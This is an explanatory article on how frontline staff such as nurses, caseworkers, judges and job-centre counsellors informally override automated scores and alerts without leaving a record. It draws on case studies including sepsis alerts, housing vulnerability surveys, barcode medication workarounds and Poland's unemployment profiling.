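# Informal Frontline Overrides of Automated Decisions as Unrecorded Oversight

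## Frontline discretion and what counts as an unrecorded override

Many organisations now give frontline workers, such as caseworkers, claims adjusters, nurses, doctors, judges and police officers, a computer-generated score, alert or recommendation on the individual cases they handle. The workers can usually still do something else. When they do, and leave no usable trace of having disagreed, they have made an informal override. This is a kind of human oversight that the organisation running the system cannot easily see or count.

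Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in early 2026, gives a plain example involving Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Some years earlier, Hart was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Because of the flag, the charge nurse told Hart to get the patient into a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart then noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he warned that a routine volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises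 blood pressure without adding fluid.

In Hart's clinical judgement, this averted a life-threatening complication. The hospital would not comment on the case. It is unclear from the account what the hospital's computers recorded about the dispute. A chart could easily include the flag and the dopamine order but no record of the argument.

### Outputs, overrides and what the system stores

The sepsis flag is an automated output, meaning any score, recommendation, alert, draft or decision that a system produces for a case. An override is any action by a frontline worker that makes the result differ from what the output called for. An override is corrective if the output was wrong and mistaken if the output was right, though often nobody knows which at the time.

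A workaround is a departure from the prescribed procedure to get past an obstacle in it. Some workarounds are also overrides. A caseworker who changes an answer on a form to lower the risk score has both worked around the procedure and overridden the output. A clerk who borrows a colleague's login because her own account is locked has used a workaround, but there is no output for her to override. A doctor who clicks "reject" and picks a reason from the menu has overridden the output while following procedure.

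How much anyone can learn about an override afterwards depends on which of three items the system stores: its output, the worker's decision and the reason for that decision.

| Grade | Output | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded override | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inferable override | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unrecorded override | Missing, or replaced by one that agrees | Usually, but with nothing to show a conflict | No |

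Anyone can find an inferable override by comparing the stored output with the stored decision, but that comparison won't reveal an unrecorded one. If a caseworker edits the form until the score matches her judgment, the database holds a score and a decision that agree, and the score she objected to is gone. Some cases fall in between. A nurse may type "fluids withheld, dialysis patient" into the notes of a hospital that does not keep its alerts. A careful reader could reconstruct what happened, but a query of the structured data would miss it.

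Evaluators run such queries. They are the developers, managers, auditors, regulators and researchers who judge a system from its data. They often have access to the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the recorded decision matches the system's output. Whenever a worker overrides the system by changing its inputs, the case counts as agreement.

Without recorded reasons, acceptances and rejections are hard to interpret. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) imagine three clinicians who see the same recommendation to start a patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, which cuts the risk of hospital admission for the condition by about 26%. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started the drug alone, so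 he refers the patient to cardiology. A third clinician, also early in her career, accepts because she accepts 95% of the system's recommendations. The log shows two acceptances and one rejection, but only the internist's response gives an evaluator much evidence about whether the recommendation was good.

Singh and colleagues sort the reasons for an override into five types. The clinician may know something about the patient that the system does not, may disagree on the same facts, may lack time or staff, may have to follow a local protocol, or may lack the skill to carry out the recommendation. Clinicians do not label their overrides this way, so someone must infer the type from patterns. Singh and colleagues propose a fuller record that would include the patient's condition, the recommendation, the response (accept, modify or reject), the action, the clinician's identity, the payment arrangement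 and the eventual outcome. This matters because overrides are common. A systematic review they cite found override rates for medication alerts ranging from 46% to 96%.

### Why workers have discretion at all

Frontline staff bent rules to fit cases long before they were given automated scores. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) applied the title term to schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and similar agencies, whose workers deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and punishments. Discretion here means a worker's freedom, by rule or in practice, to choose between courses of action. Lipsky claimed that these workers' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

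Scarcity is part of the explanation. Lipsky cites an observer's finding that one court disposed of 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. He also cites legal services lawyers who were responsible for 80 to 100 clients but worked actively on about a dozen. People in that position take shortcuts because they could not otherwise finish their work.

The rules themselves also leave room for discretion. In Lipsky's account, welfare regulations were so extensive and changed so often that nobody could follow more than the basic ones, and police officers could not arrest people for every infraction they saw. Adding rules in such a setting does not obviously reduce discretion, since someone still has to choose which to apply. Some of the work also depends on watching a person closely and responding to what the worker sees, which no form can specify in advance. The public wants agencies to be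 impartial but also to make exceptions for special circumstances.

Managers tolerate the result. Lipsky called it a "neat paradox" that workers cope in ways that contradict their agency's policy but that the agency may need to survive. He also cautioned that a well-staffed welfare office in a small, stable city might work quite differently. Strictly speaking, his definition excludes insurers and private clinics, but heavy caseloads and ill-fitting rules are common there too.

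### Discretion moves to the screen, and behind it

Computers changed who held this discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the change through Dutch student grants. Officials once knew many applicants personally and decided more or less as they saw fit. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Women could receive less than men because officials assumed they could sew their own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the decision on the screen, and after a new law in 1986 most of the remaining staff typed data from forms into the computer. Later, applicants began entering their own data.

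Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles ordinary cases, and discretion belongs to the designers and legal staff who turn a statute into software. They decide what a vague term means for everyone at once. For example, the designers of the student finance system built in a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected.

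Automation removed the prejudice of officials who looked out of the window to see who came by car, but it also stopped officials from making corrections. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. The law no longer allowed this under the automated system that began in 1990.

Bovens and Zouridis confined their argument to agencies that process thousands of routine legal decisions, and left open whether nursing, teaching or policing would follow. Most workers who override automated outputs today are at the screen-level stage, where a person and a computer are both involved in the case. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) described what was left to an official at that stage as "the manipulation of the information to achieve the desired outcome". It also reported 2007 research by Jorna and Wagenaar,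 which found that automation had concealed the discretion of operational staff instead of moving it elsewhere. That finding is hard to reconcile with the view that discretion passes to system designers. If it holds widely, an agency may believe it has removed discretion that its staff still exercise out of its sight.

In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) expect people who work with algorithms to exercise discretion at the points that the formal process doesn't cover. They expect this discretion to go unnoticed because the formal rules make the whole system look effective. They draw on Michel Crozier's study of a French state-owned industrial monopoly, where rules covered nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance crews could fix the machines, which gave them great influence, and they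 kept it as long as their work looked compliant.

### Unfamiliar cases and the people left to handle them

One such point is a case unlike any before it. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street-Level Algorithms*, argue that an official who meets a strange case can rethink the criteria before deciding. An algorithm applies a boundary fixed by its earlier training, sometimes with high confidence, and can improve only after feedback on the decision. For example, after Facebook agreed to allow photographs of breastfeeding under its nudity policy, its moderators had to decide whether a picture still qualified if the baby was not actually eating, and they debated this before settling on an answer. The later classifier applied the line set by its training data. The paper also points to courts, where judges resist and circumvent the scores meant to guide bail decisions.

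Their argument was about the classifiers of 2019. Current language models can work through an odd case at length before they answer, which weakens the contrast between deciding first and reflecting afterwards. The argument still fits the fixed risk scores that many agencies use. However well a system reasons, it cannot take a patient's dialysis catheter into account if the catheter is missing from its data. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models never have all the data that the clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions.

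Engineers encountered a version of this problem in factories and control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. As the machine improves, the cases left to the operator become rarer and harder, and the operator gets less practice. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the same ironies remained.

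People in this position can rely on automated outputs too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The charge nurse's insistence on fluids looks like an example, but hospital protocol also favoured fluids, so the two influences are hard to separate. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard an output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Not every mistaken override comes from aversion. The young nurse practitioner in the heart failure example trusted the recommendation and doubted himself.

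Safety researchers distinguish work as prescribed, the procedure on paper, from work as done. Managers tend to treat the gap as a fault to close. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) instead presents variation in how people work as an asset without which few of the usual remedies, such as procedures, training and automation, would work. Hospital alerts show how the gap opens when a policy requires more time than staff may have. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk.

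Some of the work in the gap doesn't change any decision. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (Sohn, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) describes the often invisible labour of frontline staff who carry out automated decisions and manage the friction when those decisions clash with what users expect. In *The Hidden Tier of Social Services*, Lavee interviewed 214 public-sector workers in welfare, health and education in Israel and found that the vast majority gave clients informal help beyond their formal role. Lavee offers two reasons why scholars had neglected this help, and both also apply to overrides: hidden practices are hard to study, and exposing them is unwelcome to people comfortable with the status quo.

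### Hidden safety and hidden failure

One hypothesis is that informal overrides make the system safer because workers catch wrong outputs before they do harm, so its good results depend partly on work that nobody counts. The other is that informal overrides conceal failure because workers correct the system's errors without recording them, or substitute their own preferences for its outputs, and in both cases the data mislead evaluators. Some of the most direct evidence on the question comes from child welfare offices in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and Douglas County, Colorado.

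Lipsky described examples of both that predate the use of AI. Rules barred US Veterans Administration hospitals from treating outpatients, with an exception called "Pre-Bedcare" for people awaiting admission. Doctors seem to have used the exception for patients they never expected to admit. When the agency finally allowed outpatient care, one hospital took 148 patients into the new programme in five months, including 51 directly from Pre-Bedcare, while its Pre-Bedcare list fell from 122 to 73. In 1968, Boston's housing authority adopted a rule to integrate its projects by race by offering applicants places only in the projects with the most vacancies. Staff who wanted to keep the better projects for elderly white tenants coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, lost other people's files and failed to report empty flats.

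The doctors used much the same technique to help patients as the housing staff used to defeat a civil rights measure, and in each case the paperwork looked more or less in order. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) cites research on similar behavior in newer workplaces, where warehouse workers play "work games" that subvert the metrics while they appear to comply.

Both hypotheses can be true of the same override, because hidden safety concerns what happened to the person in the case and concealment concerns what the organisation can afterwards know. The Veterans Administration doctors' entries got their patients treated but also made a bad rule look workable. Hart's refusal could have had the same two effects. If the chart shows a sepsis flag, a prompt order and no complication, someone checking the alert's performance may well count the case as a success, and the treatment of the next dialysis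 patient who sets off the flag will depend on which nurse is on shift.

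## How workers get round an automated output

Adam Hart refused an instruction aloud, and a physician overheard the argument. A worker who wants to avoid an argument can instead change what goes into the system, decide before looking at the output, delay the case or send it elsewhere, accept the output and reverse it later, or skip a required step and record it as done. An evaluator's chance of noticing depends heavily on which method she uses.

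### Changing the inputs

A worker who disagrees with a score can go back to the answers that produced it. In homelessness services, the score may decide who gets housing. Federal rules in the United States and Canada require local services to assess clients in a standard way, rank them by priority and match them to available help (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, 2025). Many communities adopted the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a survey that turns a client's answers into a score. In Los Angeles, scores run from 0 to 17, with 17 the most vulnerable. Services there once used them to order the queue for housing (*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, 2025), so one more "yes" could move a client up.

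Workers can coach clients without any bad intent. When Minnesota Housing, the state's housing agency, collected comments from service providers, one wrote that it was hard to be transparent about the tool. Telling clients that the people with the most points get referrals encourages them to give answers that raise their scores.

In an interview study by Karusala and colleagues, which Moon and colleagues summarise, caseworkers sometimes found that a client's score differed from their own view of how vulnerable the client was. They would then reassess the client to justify a match with a particular service. If the database keeps only the latest score, the override is unrecorded.

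Even when both scores are kept, the difference between them is hard to interpret. The survey relies on self-reports, and very vulnerable people cannot always speak up for themselves. Many also distrust homelessness staff because of past treatment by them. A client who says more at the second interview may be telling the truth, in which case the worker has corrected an input rather than manipulated it. Scores can also change because a different person asks the questions. NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025) describes research on this family of tools that examined both how consistently assessors score and how vulnerability really changes over time.

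An evaluator can sometimes avoid relying on the survey answers by rebuilding the score from other data. *Discretionary Trees* (2023), a machine-learning study of caseworkers' decisions, did something similar with a stand-in for the VI-SPDAT that added a point if, for example, a person was chronically homeless or had come from prison. Coaching during the survey would not necessarily affect those fields. The stand-in is only an approximation, though, so a mismatch between it and a caseworker's decision could come from an error in the stand-in.

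Much of the VI-SPDAT evidence describes past practice. The tool's maintainers had announced by December 2020 that they would phase it out, according to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024). Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has replaced it. The county's own analysis in 2018 had found that the scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. Los Angeles now uses a revised version to help determine eligibility and no longer ranks people by it, partly because White clients tended to score higher than others. Caseworkers there are presumably now most tempted to add a point when a client is near the eligibility threshold. Because the tool predicted so poorly, caseworkers who changed its scores did not necessarily make decisions less accurate.

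Police and court staff have altered data for a different reason. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021) describes fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court, where staff resisted predictive algorithms through foot-dragging and data obfuscation. Staff resented the algorithms because they feared losing their professional skills and being watched more closely by managers. Obscuring the data in those circumstances protects the worker, whatever it does for the suspect or defendant. Earlier research reviewed in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) found that court officers also adjust the criteria in a risk assessment until the result fits their own evaluation.

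Workers can also keep an input out of the system altogether. *We Would Never Write That Down* (Petersen, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Danish job centre where caseworkers had to put unemployed people into one of two legal categories, either ready for work or ready for measures to make them employable. Among themselves, the caseworkers split the second category into "light" and "heavy", depending on whether they expected the person to manage a part-time job. They used this distinction to process cases but chose not to record it. A model trained on the centre's records would treat both kinds of client as one group.

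### Deciding first and consulting the tool afterwards

In a US pretrial hearing, a judge decides whether someone who has just been arrested stays in jail, is released under conditions such as bail or electronic monitoring, or is released without conditions. The hearing often takes about five minutes. Many courts give the judge a computed score for the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of the judges then assigned to these hearings, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

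The judges invoked the scores selectively. Judge Hall admitted that "sometimes we'll use it as a justification" for a decision that a victim would not like. Judge Garcia dismissed scores she thought too high, such as that of a 62-year-old with a long criminal history who was charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. She also dismissed scores she thought too low. When a public defender cited a defendant's low score, Esthappan watched Garcia cut the lawyer off and order detention because the case involved a high-capacity gun magazine.

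Garcia's decision is at least an inferable override. She also gave her reason aloud, but that helps an evaluator only if the court keeps it in a searchable form. Hall's decisions count as agreement. If he had already made up his mind, the score did not change the outcome and there was no override. A high agreement rate in such a court would still make the score look influential.

Judges may agree with the scores less often than their decisions suggest. In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, but 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% regularly made decisions consistent with the recommendations without regularly agreeing with the scores.

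Interviews are weak evidence of whether a judge's own view or the score came first. Judge Brown described looking into a high score to see whether he agreed with it. He also described running into court unprepared, opening the file and going straight to the score. The same judge may cite the score without relying on it in one case and depend on it in the next, and the stored data would look alike.

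One employment consultant in Germany often left a new client's file unread until after the first conversation, so as to form an independent opinion. *When the System does not Fit* (Dolata, Schenk and colleagues, 2020) describes this practice. In April 2018, two observers watched 38 consultations by 14 consultants at local offices of the public employment agency in southern Germany, and interviewed most of the participants. The software was a case-management system and did not produce a risk score, so this is evidence about the order of work and not about overriding a prediction. But it suggests that deciding first can sometimes be useful. An independent view can expose an error in the file, provided that the worker then compares the two.

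Other workers read the advice but don't follow it. Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, of Utrecht University, studied Dutch police staff who ignored an algorithm's advice on fraud reports. Software can let users do this. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud* describes a tool that helps victims fill in a report and then advises them to continue or to take another step, such as contacting a legal help desk. Victims can file the report whatever the advice. An evaluator can infer an override if the police keep the advice alongside a record of what happened next, but not if the advice only appeared on the screen.

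### Delaying, or using another channel

The foot-dragging that Brayne and Christin found is hard to detect in data. A worker who doubts a recommendation might leave it until it no longer matters, or until a supervisor stops asking. The system then records a late decision or none at all. An evaluator can find the delay from timestamps but can't easily tell whether the worker chose to wait or was held up by a backlog, a staff shortage or a missing document. Deliberate delay is in practice an unrecorded override unless someone wrote down why the case was waiting.

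Sending the case through another channel can leave even less of a record. Argentina's universal child allowance reached about 4.1 million children and adolescents in the third quarter of 2024. The social security agency checks eligibility automatically against tax records, which is supposed to remove frontline discretion. For *Implementing mass policy amid social inequality*, Montesano (2025) observed the agency's counters in a district of Buenos Aires Province and interviewed 15 people at the agency, schools, health centres and other local services. An official told a mother that her child could not receive the money without an identity document: "For the State, he simply doesn't exist." After she left, the official complained to colleagues that the system didn't recognise her.

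Staff at a kindergarten in a nearby settlement went beyond their job to deal with a similar problem. A grandmother reported that her granddaughter had lost her identity document, which put the allowance at risk. The staff worked out which procedures the family needed and where to complete them, and offered to book the appointments. This is closer to a workaround than an override, because the rule stayed in force and the staff helped the family satisfy it. If it succeeded, the agency's database would show a valid document and a payment but not the kindergarten's work, so an evaluator could take the case as proof that the automated process needs no help.

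Informal channels can also shut people out. To keep the full allowance, families need a school and a health service to sign a booklet confirming attendance and check-ups. Montesano reviews earlier research which found that staff could use this role to ease or obstruct access to payments.

Official channels usually leave a better record. Dolata and colleagues report that when German employment consultants want to move a client with severe problems to a specialist team, they discuss the case face to face but also enter the client's information in the shared system. The transfer can therefore be found even though the conversation isn't recorded.

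### Accepting the output and reversing it later

A worker can also accept an output and change the result later. A doctor might sign an AI-written clinical note and amend it the next day. This is hard for an observer to catch because the acceptance and the change may be weeks apart and involve different people.

Repeated VI-SPDAT assessments come fairly close to a delayed override. The first score stands for a while, then a caseworker replaces it with one that supports a different service. A report drawn up on the day of the first decision would count the caseworker as agreeing with it. An evaluator who looked later could infer the change if the database kept each dated version, but overwriting the old entry would leave no record of it.

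Dates alone don't show why a worker changed an entry, because people's circumstances change and so does what they are willing to disclose. Moon and colleagues interviewed 31 staff in Toronto's homelessness system and observed 21 staff for about 60 hours. Toronto uses its own assessment tool, and staff keep updating the intake information as clients tell them more, so a changed entry there may be routine. Without a recorded reason, an evaluator can't distinguish a worker who has learned something new from one who disagreed all along.

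### Skipping the step and recording it as done

Some automated checks work only if a person does a physical task. In a hospital with a barcode medication system, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package of medicine. The system compares both with the order to confirm the right patient, drug, dose, route and time, and gives an alert if they do not match. A nurse who cannot scan, or who disagrees with an alert, can override the check and enter a reason.

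*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) gives the most detailed account of how these systems go wrong, and dates from the early years of the technology. The researchers studied hospitals in the Midwest and on the East Coast between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations of medication rounds, shadowed 31 nurses and interviewed 29, and spoke to pharmacists and managers. They also attended staff meetings, took part in a formal review of how the process could fail, and examined a month of override logs.

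"Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems" (2008) identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. In seven of the types, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, they recorded a medicine as given before the patient had taken it. The remaining seven involved unauthorised steps. Nurses scanned copies of patients' barcodes that staff had stuck to carts and doorjambs or wore on belt rings. They carried scanned medicines for several patients at once. When a dose required several packages, a nurse might scan one repeatedly, assuming they all contained the same thing.

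Scanning a copied wristband prevents an alert from appearing, so there may be no output to override. This is worse for an evaluator than an ordinary override because the system records a successful match between a medicine and a patient who may be in another room, and the hospital counts that record as evidence that the check is working.

The logs covered 307,698 medication administrations at four hospitals in December 2005. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications and, in a separate count, for 4.2% of patient identifications. But Koppel and colleagues list the logs as a source for only three of their 15 types of workaround, and direct observation as a source for 13. A hospital that relied on its override rate would have known very little about nurses who departed from the procedure without telling the computer.

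About 77% of the medication overrides were logged under a heading for scanning failures, and the nurse had not specified whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault. These overrides were recorded, but the logged reason would hardly help anyone decide what to fix. Barcodes could be unreadable, for example, because a label reminding staff to scan them had been stuck on top.

Sometimes a patient received the right treatment but the record was wrong. If a doctor ordered 4 mg of morphine and the pharmacy supplied a 10 mg syringe, a nurse could scan the syringe, give 4 mg and leave the automatic entry showing 10 mg. Correcting the entry took extra steps, but without a correction the chart overstated the dose by 6 mg for whoever treated the patient next.

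Those counts describe devices that are about two decades old and should not be taken as current failure rates, but the underlying problem persisted in later studies. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation at four Dutch hospitals from 2014 to 2016 and still treated nurses' workarounds as a possible threat to medication safety. A later review of qualitative research, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, found that poor fit with clinical work, interruptions and incomplete documentation could easily undermine the benefits of barcodes.

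Office workers take shortcuts with records too. The German consultants had to document every contact with a client, and one compared the job to keeping a diary for 300 people. Some kept a file of stock paragraphs to paste into the system, and others jotted down keywords and wrote up the conversation afterwards. One often omitted the legally required agreement at the first meeting if the client already had another job lined up. Dolata and colleagues do not report that consultants recorded things that had not happened, so this is milder than scanning a doorjamb. But an evaluator can learn little from a stock paragraph about what a particular client said, and cannot tell an undocumented contact from no contact.

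Frontline staff still work around required data entry. *Workarounds to Mandated Data Practices* (2026) used observation and focus groups of 25 people to examine child welfare and homelessness organisations in Canada, where much of the infrastructure for social services has gone digital over the past decade. It covers the data work that organisations demand of staff before any system produces a score. If workers are already adapting the records to get through the day, a predictive system built on those records will include those adaptations. Researchers at Trent University, who spent two years speaking to people in the same two sectors, warned in The Conversation's *Technology is far from a silver bullet for solving homelessness* that governments may adopt new tools without evidence or enough thought about the problems they can cause.

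### Protecting a client or saving time

Whether a workaround saves time is a rough guide to why someone used it. Scanning a barcode on a doorjamb, carrying several patients' medicines at once and pasting stock text all make the job quicker. A caseworker who repeats an interview like the VI-SPDAT has some other reason, because in Allegheny County it took 45 minutes and former clients worried that it could retraumatise people. The kindergarten staff in Argentina also had another reason, since they took on work that belonged to somebody else.

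The guide can be wrong about both extra effort and saved time. Extra effort can help a favoured client and harm others, as when, in Lipsky's account, Boston's housing staff coached white applicants. Workers may also use the time they save to help clients. The German consultants said they wanted to give people emotional support and help them find lasting work, and that typing during meetings got in the way. Dolata and colleagues could not check this against the clients' experience. Ten of the 38 clients did not give an interview, and the rest mostly offered general praise without commenting on particular habits.

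The nurses' workarounds in Koppel's study are just as hard to classify. Some nurses left a sleeping patient unscanned, or muted an alarm so that it wouldn't disturb anyone. Doing so spares the patient some discomfort and saves the nurse trouble, but it also removes a safety check. Koppel and colleagues described the medication errors that each workaround might cause. They did not measure how many patients it harmed or helped, so their study can't show which workarounds were worth the risk.

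When help is scarce, protecting one client may harm another. A caseworker who raises a client's place in the housing queue pushes somebody else down, and that person may have a caseworker who follows the rules. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) uses the term "process-oriented harms" for damage that algorithmic decision-making does to the fairness of the decision process. Unrecorded overrides can do similar damage. The caseworker deals with her own client in person but usually knows the person who loses the place only as a database entry.

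| Route | Example | Trace left |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or coaching the inputs | A caseworker repeats a housing assessment until the score supports a referral | A score and referral that agree. Unrecorded, unless the earlier answers survive |
| Deciding first and consulting the tool afterwards | A judge cites a risk score because it supports a decision already made | Counts as agreement. If the judge departs from the score, the override is inferable |
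| Delaying | A police officer drags his feet over a recommendation | An output with a late or missing decision. The delay is visible but the disagreement is usually unrecorded |
| Using another channel | Kindergarten staff help a family replace a lost identity document | A valid document and a payment. The informal help is unrecorded |
| Accepting the output and reversing it later | A doctor signs an AI-written note and amends it the next day | Inferable if the system keeps dated versions. Unrecorded if it overwrites them |
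| Skipping the step and recording it as done | A nurse scans a copy of a patient's barcode on a doorjamb | A successful scan. Unrecorded |

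## Why disagreement stays off the record

Most of the workers described so far had an official way to disagree. Nurses could log a barcode override, and judges could openly depart from a risk score. Many still preferred to change an input or skip a step, probably because an official override has drawbacks for the person who makes it.

A worker who thinks an output is wrong can override it officially, work around it quietly, or comply. An official override takes time and usually a written justification, and some procedures also require a supervisor's approval. It also exposes her to blame, because if the case goes badly, a reviewer will find her name next to a rejected recommendation. If she complies instead, she can point to the output, as Judge Hall did with risk scores. A quiet override is quick and draws no attention, but it is hard to defend if anyone discovers it, because she has no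 record of her reasons and may have entered something false.

Her choice also depends on how sure she is and how much harm she expects. Suppose an official rejection takes five minutes. She will probably take the time to stop a dangerous drug dose, but perhaps not to correct a slightly high score that may change nothing. The rejections on file will then mostly record confident disagreement about serious matters. Milder doubts will look like agreement, even if there are enough of them to reveal a systematic fault.

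### Explaining only the rejections

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration cases officials should consider next, and for what action. The tool applies fixed rules, and an official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained parts of the internal documentation after a year of freedom of information requests. According to its report, *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

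The explanation rule clearly makes rejecting more work, but the time limits are harder to interpret. If officials have longer to reverse a rejection, there is more time to talk them out of it. But careful officials might hesitate to accept when an acceptance soon becomes final.

ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's information regulator, on a dispute over one such request, records the Home Office's position that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. The department also said it had no targets for acceptances or rejections, unlike some insurers. Accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system. The Commissioner accepted this account, but was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, not on how carefully staff review recommendations.

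Accepting a recommendation also takes some work, because the official must then enter the action in a second system. This may let officials override a recommendation without recording their disagreement, by accepting it and never entering the action. There is no evidence that anyone does this. Counting acceptances would miss such cases, but an evaluator could find them by comparing the two systems.

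Both sides could be right about the tool. A manager can encourage rejections while the form discourages them, and staff with a backlog may avoid extra typing even if nobody counts how often they reject. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, submitted to the regulator in August 2025, alleges that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Chiusi (2026) still called the tool opaque in *Automated Discrimination*, an October 2026 report for the Open Rights Group.

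The evidence for the tilt is a campaign group's reading of partly redacted manuals, and it does not show how many decisions the tilt changes. Measuring that would require rejection rates from before and after a change to the form. The rule is also defensible, because officials who had to explain every acceptance would spend far more time typing and would probably start pasting in stock text, a problem that also affects the reason codes on clinical alerts.

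### How Poland profiled the unemployed

Poland's job centres provide much fuller evidence. Between 2014 and 2019, they had to put every unemployed person into one of three "profiles of assistance" with the help of a computer questionnaire. The labour ministry promoted this as an objective replacement for frontline staff's subjective assessments. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018) studied what happened in practice in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

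The software filled in eight of the questionnaire's 24 answers from data the job centre already held, such as age, sex, education and length of unemployment. A client counsellor employed by the job centre filled in the other 16 while interviewing the client. The counsellor asked open questions but had to choose from a fixed list of answers. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list from clients, whom it suspected of giving false answers to get services.

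Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, with a maximum total of 155, and a higher total meant lower "employability". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska analysed the scoring in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* after campaigners had won its release in court. A client who had registered mainly to get health insurance received 4 points for that answer, and one who thought the job centre should find him work received 7. Wanting training or suitable job offers scored 0. Being a woman added one point.

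| Profile | Points | What the person could get | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–22 | Mainly job placement, plus some profile II services if the job centre considered them justified | 2% |
| II | 23–59 | The widest range, including placement, counselling, training, apprenticeships, business start-up subsidies and subsidised jobs | 65% |
| III | 60 or more | No regular services. Two optional programmes and outsourced help, both rarely available | 33% |

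The shares come from Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*. Profile II let people apply for services, but job centres had too little money to help everyone who qualified. Profile III shut perhaps 300,000 to 400,000 people a year out of most support. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found this discriminatory, which was one reason the government withdrew the system in 2019.

Profile III also had one advantage, because people in it kept their free health insurance without having to look for work, and job centres did not sanction them. A counsellor who moved a sick client from profile II to profile III might therefore be protecting him from demands he could not meet, or cutting him off from training he wanted. Judging whether such a change helped requires knowing what the client needed.

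### What a counsellor had to do to change a profile

The software calculated a profile, which the counsellor could change only by typing a justification. The software recorded the change, and the ministry could inspect it. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system".

The ministry's manual allowed counsellors to change a client's profile when they sensed a discrepancy between his attitude and his answers, which is a reason to doubt the client. A counsellor who trusted the client but doubted the formula had less basis for a change, particularly as the ministry was keeping the scoring secret from the public. Clients were also unlikely to press for a change. They had no right of appeal, and one told the researchers that he did not know which profile he had or what the profiles were.

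In a 2015 letter to job-centre directors, the ministry reported that counsellors had changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. The rate was also below 4% in later figures. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Poland had an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014. If each counsellor had profiled that many people once, a rate of 0.58% would mean about 1.4 changes per counsellor, or fewer than three for each counsellor who had made any. So hardly any counsellors can have changed profiles often.

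Lack of time was one deterrent. According to ministry statistics from December 2014, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. A justification that took two minutes to type would have lengthened the average interview by almost 40%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the counsellors' reluctance partly to this extra work and partly to the possibility of a ministry check.

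### What happened during the interview

Counsellors still had much influence over the result, because they decided how to ask the questions and which answers to tick. Some just read the questions aloud, while others rephrased the official language in everyday terms. One question asked what the client was able or ready to do to improve his chances of finding work. The hidden answers included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, working without a contract and going abroad. Few clients would think of all these unprompted, and an experienced counsellor said of this question, "Here we need to steer".

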